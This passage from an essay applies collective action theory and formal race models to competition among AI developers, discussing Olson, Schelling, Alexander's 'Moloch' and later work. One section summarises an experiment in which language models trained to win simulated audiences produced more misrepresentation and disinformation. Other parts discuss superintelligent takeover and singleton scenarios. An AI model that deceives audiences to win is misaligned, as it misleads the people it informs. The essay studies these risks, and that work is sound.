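| 2 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | – |

A developer that switches from cooperating to defecting saves 7 and loses 2, so it gains 5 whatever the others do. This makes the game a five-player prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer ends up with 0 when each could have had 3. The five developers are also an intermediate group in Olson's sense, because none will give up 7 to gain 2, but each can notice what the others do.

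Yet four developers can still gain by cooperating without the fifth. They get 1 each, instead of the 0 they would get if everyone defected, while the fifth gets 8. Schelling used *k* for the smallest number of cooperators who are better off than they would be under universal defection. Here *k* is 4, since three cooperators would lose 1 each. The four may well resent the free rider, but they would be worse off if they all stopped cooperating.

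They may still not keep to the agreement. One of the four could get 6 by leaving if the other three kept testing. But those three would then get −1 each and would do better to stop, leaving the defector with 0 instead of the 1 it got as a member. A member that expects this will stay. The same threat doesn't hold a coalition of five together, because the remaining four still gain from testing if one leaves. Without enforcement, an agreement among all five may therefore shrink to four, probably after the developers quarrel over which of them gets to leave. A penalty of more than 5 for defecting would keep all five in.

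A rule can also change the payoffs by changing how others interpret a choice. Schelling noted that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, while a baseball batter whose league requires one does not. Similarly, investors might take one AI company's voluntary pause as a sign that its new model was disappointing, but they would have no reason to think so if every company had to pause.

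### Tipping

Some groups need a push to start cooperating but no enforcement afterwards. Suppose the cooperators in the example share their test results, so each developer's testing is worth 4 to every cooperator but still 2 to a defector. A cooperator then gets 4*m* − 7. No developer will start alone, because a single cooperator gets −3. Two cooperators get 1 each, so *k* has fallen to 2. But either of them could get 2 by leaving.

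When three developers cooperate, each gets 5 and would get only 4 by leaving, so all three stay. A fourth developer gets 9 by joining them and 6 by staying out, and the fifth then gets 13 instead of 8. Universal defection and universal cooperation are both stable, as in the assurance game, and three cooperators are enough to tip the group from one to the other. So *k* and the tipping point can differ. Two cooperators are better off than if nobody cooperated, but cooperation lasts only if at least three take part.

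Schelling then dropped the assumption that everyone is alike. Suppose developer A will test whatever happens, B will test if one other does, C if two others do, D if three do and E if all four do. A's decision leads B to test, then C, D and E. If B needs two others instead of one, A tests alone, though four of the five developers are as willing as before. The developers' average willingness would be a poor guide to the outcome, which depends on whether there is a gap in the sequence.

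All of this requires people to see how many others are cooperating. Schelling observed that concealed weapons, whether handguns or nuclear arms, leave everyone else unsure what situation they are in. Secret training of AI models would have the same effect, and could keep a group below its tipping point even if enough developers were willing to cooperate.

### Frontier developers and their followers

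The frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, look like an intermediate group. They are few enough to watch one another's releases, and none has an obvious reason to bear the whole burden of restraint. If they are such a group, Olson's theory does not settle whether they will cooperate, which is more encouraging than Hardin's prediction that herders will ruin a shared pasture.

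If there are only a few AI developers, they could also find it easier to cooperate against the public. In *Group Size Paradox* (2025), Pecorino describes Olson's conclusion that concentrated interests tend to defeat diffuse ones in politics because they are easier to organise. A handful of companies that can agree on safety tests can also agree to lobby against a law that would require them. The people the law would protect are far more numerous and much closer to a latent group. Even a perfect agreement among the developers would fall short of what the public needs if each company counted only the harm an accident would do to itself.

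Whether the frontier developers can leave anyone out depends on whether the benefit they seek is what Olson called an inclusive good or an exclusive one. A tax cut for an industry is an inclusive good. A firm that enjoys it without having lobbied for it takes little or nothing from the firms that did, so they can tolerate free riders and welcome new members. A cartel's high price is an exclusive good. Customers will buy only so much at that price, so every sale an outsider makes is one the members lose. One outsider that can expand cheaply may take the whole gain. A cartel therefore needs nearly every firm in the industry, which gives each firm the power to hold out for a larger share.

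Schelling described the same contrast in terms of *k*. If shipowners want a lighthouse, *k* is the number of owners needed to spread the cost thinly enough, and it stays the same however many other ships use the light. When whalers agree to limit their catch, the result depends on how many whalers stay outside the agreement. If enough of them hunt freely, the whalers who limit their catch can't gain by it, however many they are.

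Restraint by AI developers probably has features of both. Fewer accidents benefit everyone, as a lighthouse does. But a developer that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. These rivals include developers somewhat behind the frontier that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

If each defector in the original example also takes business worth 2 from each cooperator, four cooperators facing one defector get −1 each instead of 1, and the defector gets 16 instead of 8. This raises *k* from 4 to 5, so any one of the five can wreck the agreement by staying out. The penalty needed to make cooperation the dominant strategy rises from 5 to 13.

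The next table adds followers that could join the agreement but might not. The last column shows the case where only the original five cooperate and they lose business to every follower.

| Developers in all | *k* if defectors take no business | *k* if defectors take business | Payoff to each of the original five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | −1 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | −3 |

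If defectors take no business, followers are like ships that use the lighthouse without paying, and *k* stays at 4. If they do take business, the original five can tolerate one follower outside the agreement but not two.

The result depends heavily on how much business each follower takes. With two followers, the five still gain from cooperating if each follower takes less than 1.5 from each of them. With ten followers, the limit is 0.3. A company whose models are much weaker may take very little, so the number of companies releasing open-weight models doesn't show whether the leaders would gain by holding back. Knowing how many customers would switch would be more useful. The example also assumes that one developer's testing is useful whatever the rest do. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe for everybody, *k* would be high even if no customers switched.

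Selective incentives could make staying out less attractive. The cooperating developers could share safety tools only with one another, for example, or governments could buy only from companies that had kept to the agreement. The members could also pay a follower to join, but the closer *k* is to the total number of developers, the more each holdout can demand. Any offer has to reach a follower before the follower releases an open-weight model, because the follower can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

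## The multipolar trap: Alexander's argument and the replies to it

Olson and Schelling asked when a group with a common interest will act on it. Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which gave AI writers the term "multipolar trap", is about what competition does to groups that fail to act. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", which blames Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, for prisons, armies and factories. Alexander uses the name for incentives that keep a system going even though everyone in it hates it.

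His argument has five steps:

1. A competition rewards success at one thing, such as making a profit, winning votes or having offspring.
2. Competitors find that they can get more of it by giving up something else they value.
3. Those who give it up prosper, and those who refuse fall behind and eventually disappear.
4. Once all the survivors have made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead any more, but the thing they gave up is gone.
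5. The process repeats with other values until the competitors have nothing left to trade away.

### Three kinds of example

The essay's fourteen numbered examples don't all work in the same way. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which a thousand companies farm fish in a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean, but each company's waste costs every company $1 a month, so without filters nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month and removes one company's waste. If every company uses one, each earns $700. But a company that switches its filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, whatever the other 999 do.

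A fine of more than $299 a month would keep the lake clean. Schelling's *k*, the smallest number of cooperators who do better than if nobody cooperated, is 301 here. With 301 filters running, each filter user makes $1 a month, while the 699 free riders make $301 each.

Another example involves no such choice. Some rats reach an island full of food, where they have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and more of its members survive each generation than of the other rats, until no rat makes art. This selection process requires only that the sects differ, that young rats take after their parents and that food is scarce. As in Hardin's argument against appeals to conscience, a sect that chose to limit its births would be outbred by the others.

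Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts, as Hardin had argued about competing species. If artists outnumber foragers by a thousand to one, but foragers multiply 5 per cent faster in each generation, the foragers will catch up after about 142 generations.

The young must also stay in their parents' sect. The essay later gives a human example, Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculated that if they began as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per couple, while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. But they also admitted that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults, though they expect to keep more of their own. At that rate, only 1.6 of the eight children would stay, too few to replace their parents.

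Other examples fit neither pattern. In a dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Somebody who has bid 90 cents and is outbid at $1 will lose 90 cents by stopping, but only 10 cents by winning at $1.10, so the bids can climb far past a dollar.

| Example | Type | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Fish farms | Prisoner's dilemma | A fine of more than $299 a month |
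| Arms races | Prisoner's dilemma, or an assurance game if each state arms only out of fear | Enforcement, or inspection if fear is the only motive |
| Rats on the island | Selection | A limit on births that binds every sect |
| Cancer | Selection among cells | An immune system |
| Sweatshops | Both: owners choose low wages, and those who don't go bankrupt | A minimum wage that binds every competitor |
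| Poor statistics in science | Assurance game | Scientists and journals changing their methods together |
| Dollar auction | Escalation | Bidders who see where the rules lead and stay out |

The multipolar trap is broader than Hardin's tragedy. Hardin's herders share a pasture and choose how much of it to use, whereas cancer cells make no choices and rival armies aren't using up a shared resource. It is also less exact. Gordon's fishery model can be used to calculate how many boats will go to sea before profits vanish. Alexander wrote only that values disappear when competition is "sufficiently intense", and he gave no way to measure intensity in advance. If a value survives, a defender can always reply that the competition wasn't intense enough. Identifying a multipolar trap also gives little guidance on the remedy, since a fine that would work on fish farmers would have no effect on cancer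 cells.

### Four restraints and a single ruler

Alexander knew that the world is better than his argument seems to imply, and he gave four reasons for this.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals there have more food than they can eat and for a while don't need to compete. Alexander thought humanity was living through a similar period, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the "dream time". The second is physical limits. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so beyond some point further cruelty is no longer profitable.

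He called the third utility maximisation, meaning that many competitions reward people for giving others what they want. A coffee plantation has to sell coffee that customers like and offer jobs that workers will take. The fourth is coordination, which requires an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments provide both, and so do students who shun classmates for cheating.

He expected technology to weaken all four. Hanson has written about a future with emulations, or "ems", which are copies of human minds run on computers. Ems could copy themselves until they filled every available computer, so they would soon use up any surplus, and a nine-month pregnancy wouldn't limit how fast they multiplied. With robots to pick its coffee, the plantation wouldn't need to attract workers, and it wouldn't have to serve its customers' interests if a pesticide made them sick without their knowing why.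 The internet helps people organise, but it also lets them trade in ways that no authority can trace or stop. A superintelligence would be stronger than any group that tried to coordinate against it.

Alexander saw two likely endings. In one, which he took from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superintelligence turns everything into paper clips or pursues some other arbitrary goal. In the other, competing brain emulations edit out of themselves whatever doesn't help them compete. They might eventually edit out consciousness, leaving what Nick Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

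Alexander thought partial remedies fail because whoever adopts them still has outside competitors. A king can stop his subjects from racing one another, but he may turn out to be a tyrant, and his kingdom still has to compete with its neighbours. A community that bans dangerous research can still fall to one that doesn't. Alexander concluded that the only lasting answer was to put a "Gardener" that cares about human values in charge of the whole universe. He thought this was possible because of another idea from Bostrom, that the first machine able to improve itself might get far enough ahead to suppress every rival. Bostrom calls such an authority a singleton.

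The five steps don't support this conclusion well enough. A single ruler helps only if it has the right values, and the paper-clip machine is a single ruler too. Once it is in charge, nobody can correct it. The conclusion also assumes that every arrangement short of universal control will eventually fail. The farmers in the essay sign a pact to use filters, but it has no penalties and collapses when one of them refuses to join. Alexander granted that a government could solve the farmers' problem by enforcing a rule, but he thought governments and other enforcers can fall into traps of their own. He didn't discuss Elinor Ostrom's field evidence on users who enforce their own rules. Martin Sustrik later compared the essay with that evidence.

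### Ricón on repeated play and imperfect selfishness

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, published on the blog Nintil around the end of 2015, José Luis Ricón argued that most of these traps are escapable. In his view, Alexander had assumed that people are completely selfish, and many of the problems would go away if they were only 95 per cent selfish. People also usually deal with the same partners repeatedly, which gives them a reason to cooperate that they wouldn't have in a single round. Ricón cited an experiment in which real prisoners often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

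The essay opens with an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who refuses or objects. Ricón replied that somebody would complain at a family dinner, the relatives would agree and wouldn't kill one another, and the idea would spread from friend to friend until the system collapsed. This is a sensible way out of an assurance game, in which people need only learn that others also want to stop, but it is riskier than he suggested because a single informer could get the family killed.

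For the fish farms he proposed a contract that takes effect only if all thousand farmers sign it, after which a court can fine anyone who turns off a filter. No farmer is tempted to stay out and pollute while the others sign, because without his signature there is no contract and he earns nothing, instead of the $700 a month he would earn by signing.

But the contract also gives every farmer a veto. Ricón considered a farmer who demands a payment *P* from each of the others before signing. That farmer would get 700 + 999*P*, and the others would get 700 − *P* each. The others would still gain if *P* were almost $700, so the holdout could demand nearly $700,000 a month in total. Ricón would leave such disputes to the courts. Another solution is to let the contract take effect with 900 signatures, so that no single farmer could block it. The signers would then make $600 each, but the hundred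 outsiders would make $900 each, so every farmer would prefer to be an outsider.

Alexander could accept all this, since a contract backed by a court is an enforceable agreement, which is what he meant by coordination. The two disagree mainly about how often people will coordinate without a government forcing them to. For AI, much depends on who the rivals are. Two companies in the same country could sign a binding contract, if competition law allowed it, but two rival governments have no court that can reliably fine them.

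Ricón also disputed some of the essay's examples on factual grounds. If governments had to keep cutting taxes and rules to attract business, he wrote, the whole world would look like Hong Kong. He cited research that found some competition of this kind over labour protection but none over air pollution. He also denied that everyone would like to stop corporate subsidies, because the companies that receive them and their employees want them to continue.

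Ricón's optimism did not extend to ems or to a superintelligence with bad values. He offered no solution to either on Nintil, and wrote only that people were mostly safe until they arrived. He suspected that Alexander had made ordinary problems look worse by mixing them with these two. As an alternative to a benevolent superintelligence, he suggested many overlapping institutions and a little altruism, which he thought would also be difficult to achieve, but somewhat easier.

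### Mowshowitz on imperfect competition

Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewed the fourteen examples in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) and found that most of them had turned out much better than the argument implies. Coffee growers don't keep poisoning their customers, most people die of something other than cancer, and dollar auctions haven't become widespread online. He also pointed out that the United States had long complained that its allies spent too little on their armies. That example is weaker now, because in 2025 NATO members set a target of spending 5 per cent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035.

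Mowshowitz gave his explanation in a follow-up post, *Perfect Competition*. Economists call competition perfect when there are many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information and free entry and exit. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and no seller can afford to spend anything on other goals. Mowshowitz agreed that perfect competition would destroy everything else of value, but he concluded that real competition must be imperfect because plenty of value remains. Even farmers' markets, a common textbook example, are far from perfect.

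He also doubted that a society at the bottom could stay there. People with nothing to spare stop raising children, repairing roads and enforcing norms, so the next shock destroys the social order and another replaces it. This is a reason to doubt the fifth step of the argument, although the society escapes the trap only by collapsing.

Alexander had already answered this in his essay, where he admitted that the world still has art and friendship but put this down to a temporary surplus and to limits that technology will remove. A good past therefore can't refute his forecast, but it does count against his use of present-day examples to support it. Mowshowitz, in turn, conceded that humanity's habit of putting off disaster would not work against artificial general intelligence or any similarly powerful optimiser.

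The market for frontier AI is far from perfectly competitive. It has only a few developers, their products differ, and entry costs billions of dollars. A company with that much money can afford three more months of testing, but it may race anyway because it expects the winner to gain an enormous prize. Mowshowitz described something similar as "super-perfect" competition, in which too many companies enter a market and accept losses in the hope of dominating it later. His examples were ride-hailing apps and, at times, airlines. So developers with money to spare won't necessarily spend it on safety.

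In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz also warned that the expectation of ruthless competition often does more harm than the competition itself, because people give things up before anyone forces them to. In an assurance game, arguments about multipolar traps may lead a developer to release early because it expects its rivals to do so.

### The term in AI writing

The idea spread quickly among people who worried about AI. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote in *Moloch* that the institute might study the idea. The forum LessWrong has a page on Moloch that quotes Alexander's account as its definition.

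The term's meaning loosened as it spread. Yudkowsky called a chapter of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* "Moloch's Toolbox", but many of the problems in it involve no race. In one example, investors believe that only red-haired founders succeed. A start-up needs several rounds of funding, so an early investor who knows better can't profit from backing a blonde founder if later investors will refuse. Nobody gains by keeping the prejudice, and they could all drop it together, which makes this closer to an assurance game.

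Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is closer to Alexander's fears about technology. It considers inventions that would devastate civilisation by default, including ones that tempt many people to do small harms that add up to a catastrophe. Bostrom discusses very intensive policing and strong global governance as possible protections, but does not claim that the world should adopt them now.

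Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, brought Moloch to a wider audience with a TED talk about competition in AI. In 2023 she also discussed it on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in an episode called *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all*, which also covered healthy competition and the incentives of social media companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that as AI replaces people at work and in government, institutions will have less and less reason to serve them.

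### An experiment on winning audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win over an audience makes it less honest. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

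During training, a model wrote two messages about the same item. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty audience members with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and chose one. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of them preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also taught it to predict their comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The next table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

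| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

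Nine of the ten rates went up, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The largest rise was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which increased by 188.6 per cent, but from a low starting point. In one post, a model trained with text feedback gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news article had reported at least 78. The trained Qwen won 57.5 per cent of its social media contests against the untrained version.

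El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one written after. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated audience.

The evidence that winning required dishonesty is weaker. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent, while text feedback increased misrepresentation by 14 per cent and raised the win rate slightly less, by 5.9 points. When Qwen learned only to imitate winning sales pitches, its misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent, but it won just 50.08 per cent of its contests, almost no improvement.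 With text feedback, Llama did better on social media while spreading less disinformation.

The experiment bears mainly on the second step of Alexander's argument, that competitors can get ahead by giving up something valuable. It suggests that this can happen without anyone intending it, since nobody asked the models to lie. It doesn't test the third step, because no honest seller went out of business. The audience also could not find out that a message was false. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it, warn other buyers or avoid the seller in future.

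## Formal models of an AI race and what they assume

Alexander gave no way to measure how intense a competition has to be before competitors start giving things up. Formal models of an AI race are attempts to do this for one of those things, safety. Several build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

### Capability minus safety

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

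The maximum *μ* sets how much capability matters. If it is 10, teams often differ by several points of capability, and dropping every precaution gains a team only one point. If it is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on precautions. The other parameter is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so with an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

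Suppose there are five teams, *μ* is 2, enmity (*e*) is 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level, *s*, by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning is worth *s*, so the gain is 0.005*s*. The loss is 0.002, because the team already had a one-in-five chance of winning and its AI would now be 0.01 less safe. The two are equal when *s* is 0.4. All five teams choose that level, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. In general, with *n* teams, *s* equals *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

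This is a collective action problem. Each team has an 8 per cent chance of winning with an AI that works, and would have a 20 per cent chance if all five took full precautions. But if only one team took full precautions, it would win about 3 per cent of the time.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered better-informed teams. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

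When every team knows every capability, the danger depends on the gap in capability between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must set its own safety level below *s* by at least the gap. With an enmity (*e*) of 1, the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will try to overtake whenever it can do so with a safety level above zero. The leader can prevent this only by choosing a safety level no higher than the gap. A gap of 0.3 therefore means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Lower enmity allows more safety, because the leader's safety level is the gap divided by *e*.

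The next table gives the percentage chance of disaster that their formulas produce in five cases.

| Teams | *μ* | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.7 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 27 |

The danger usually rises with the number of teams and with how much they know, but there are exceptions to both. In the third row, where capability matters little and enmity is moderate, two teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. In the last two rows, going from two teams to five slightly reduces the danger when each knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

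In the model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a state with a lower score win sometimes. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that the race is close, which tempts both to cut corners, or that it is lopsided, which lets them relax. The paper found public information riskier than private information only when the race was highly decisive.

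The researchers illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers picked their few cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't test it, but this one does show a state racing to overcome a lead that didn't exist.

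Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's count equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows either side's capabilities, each state may choose only half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, because its own carelessness does less to spoil its victory.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled how a race depends on how quickly each firm learns that its rival has stopped. Two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes past a certain point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, finding out faster can also do harm,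 because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. In their later model, Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Secrecy about capabilities can therefore make a race safer, but secrecy about whether developers are holding back makes it more dangerous. In practice it is hard to reveal restraint without also revealing capabilities, because an inspector who checks that a company has stopped training a model will probably learn something about how good the model is.

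### More rivals and safer technology

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI either safer or more dangerous. A University of Chicago article on the research, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, explains that extra resources may help when there are few firms, because each firm then has enough to invest in both. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in some markets.

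In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated the potential losses from a race in a hypothetical scenario. Several AI laboratories start with a system that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards one that surpasses human experts in every field. The next table compares the results of the race with those under a common rule that sets every laboratory's pace to maximise their joint payoff.

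| Scenario | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 28 | 53 |
| Three race | 18 | 75 |
| Four or five race | 15 | 81 |
| Three race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 69 | 6 |

The figures for three racing laboratories are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the competition until three laboratories chose that pace. The other rows follow from the model. They suggest that without the prize for being early, the laboratories would slow down a great deal, even though each would still take into account only a third of the danger it created.

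The two models differ on what one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a company that credibly commits to slowing down can lead its rivals to do the same. In Gan's model, rivals may partly slow down, or may speed up if the prize is small compared with what each laboratory would keep anyway. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

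Better safety technology doesn't always reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In one example, the state that is behind can hold back if deploying its most powerful version carries an 18 per cent chance of disaster. If safety research cuts that to 16 per cent, both states deploy immediately, and the total risk goes up. Further improvements reduce the risk again.

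Gan found a milder version of this effect. When all laboratories devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, they race harder, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 per cent.

Stafford and colleagues found that a closer race is sometimes safer. A capable state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy may be able to win only by cutting corners on safety, whereas one that has caught up has a fair chance of winning without doing so. In Armstrong's model with public information, by contrast, a closer race is always more dangerous.

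### When regulation helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when safety rules would do more good than harm. The developers in their model race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so successful behaviour spreads without anyone working out an equilibrium. A careless developer works faster than a careful one but risks a setback that wipes out all its gains.

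In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any profits along the way. The next table applies the model's payoffs to such a race, ignoring those profits and the cost of precautions. Careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, and reaching the prize sooner makes it worth proportionately more. One unit is the payoff each developer would get if both were careful.

| Chance of a setback | Careless, rival careful | Both careful | Both careless | Careful, rival careless | Game |
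|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Assurance game |

Han and colleagues distinguish three zones by the chance of a setback. Below 33 per cent, developers do better if all are careless, and safety rules would hold them back. Above 78 per cent, careful behaviour spreads without rules. In between is a "dilemma zone", where developers would be better off if all were careful but carelessness spreads, so regulation helps. Adding developers widens this zone, because it takes only one careless developer to win the race.

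In the dilemma zone, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of a setback is 67 per cent or less, and this requires enforcement. When the chance is higher, the race is an assurance game, in which inspection may be enough.

The model also includes only the developers' gains and losses. If the chance of a setback is 30 per cent, leaving careless developers alone might make sense when the setback is a failed product, but it would be reckless when the setback is a catastrophe for everybody. *To regulate or not* reports that sharing the harm among the racers doesn't change the results for short races, but this version still leaves out losses to anyone else.

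If the prize is far off and developers depend mainly on their current profits, careful behaviour tends to win, and Han and colleagues suggest less monitoring where the danger is low. In short races, punishing every unsafe developer discourages useful innovation when the risk is low. Later research, which *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises, found that punishing only those that break a voluntary commitment avoids some of this overregulation and still reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone.

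### Two beliefs that decide the game

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma usually emphasise how much the winner would take. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes and disputes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be unstable because a state that fell months behind might stay behind for good. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack, but a country without superintelligence couldn't build it in time to respond. He thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

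A single payoff table can represent both sides of this dispute. Suppose two developers would share 100 equally if both held back. If there is no disaster, a developer that races alone gets either 90 or 60 and its rival gets the rest, while if both race, each gets 50 on average. The chance of disaster is the same whether one developer races or both do, and a disaster leaves both with 0.

| Outcome for one developer | 20% chance of disaster, winner takes 90 | 60% chance of disaster, winner takes 90 | 20% chance of disaster, winner takes 60 |
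|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 72 | 36 | 48 |
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both race | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game if the chance of disaster rises enough or the winner's share falls enough. The threshold is a 44 per cent chance of disaster if the winner takes 90, and 17 per cent if it takes 60. If the winner takes everything, the threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. This calculation treats a disaster as no worse than losing the race completely. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* assumes that a disaster would be far worse, so its thresholds are lower.

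The bottom rows show why fear of disaster may not stop a developer from racing. Against a rival that will race anyway, a developer in the first column gets 40 by racing and 8 by holding back. In the second column, where the danger is three times as great, it gets 20 by racing and 4 by holding back, so racing is still five times as good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from similar reasoning that developers will race however large the catastrophe would be. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the Chicago researchers, uses this argument to explain why firms might race even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. But the argument applies only to a developer that expects its rival to race, because if the rival holds back, the developer that races creates all of the danger itself.

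It also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is 10 per cent with one racer and 40 per cent with two, and that the winner takes 60 and the loser 40. A developer then gets 54 by racing against a rival that holds back, which beats the 50 from joint restraint. If its rival races, it gets 36 by holding back and 30 by racing too, which makes this a game of chicken.

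Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, took an approach closer to the assurance game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They listed five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- **High trust:** each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** the companies gain a lot if all of them cooperate.
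- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
- **Shared downside:** the companies do badly if none of them cooperates.

The last four factors correspond to the four payoffs in the table. Reducing the winner's take from 90 to 60, for example, lowers both exposure and advantage.

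How much trust a developer needs depends on the other four factors. In the second column, it should hold back if it is more than 53 per cent sure that its rival will too. In the third column, it has to be more than 80 per cent sure, because racing against a restrained rival, rather than holding back, lowers its payoff by only 2. So Katzke and Futerman's case for a "trust dilemma" between states still depends on verification.

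The heads of several AI companies have said publicly that they would like everyone to slow down, but this is little evidence of which column they think their companies are in, because a developer prefers joint restraint to joint racing in all three. It would be more informative to know whether a company would speed up if it were certain its rivals had stopped.

### How talk of a race can start one

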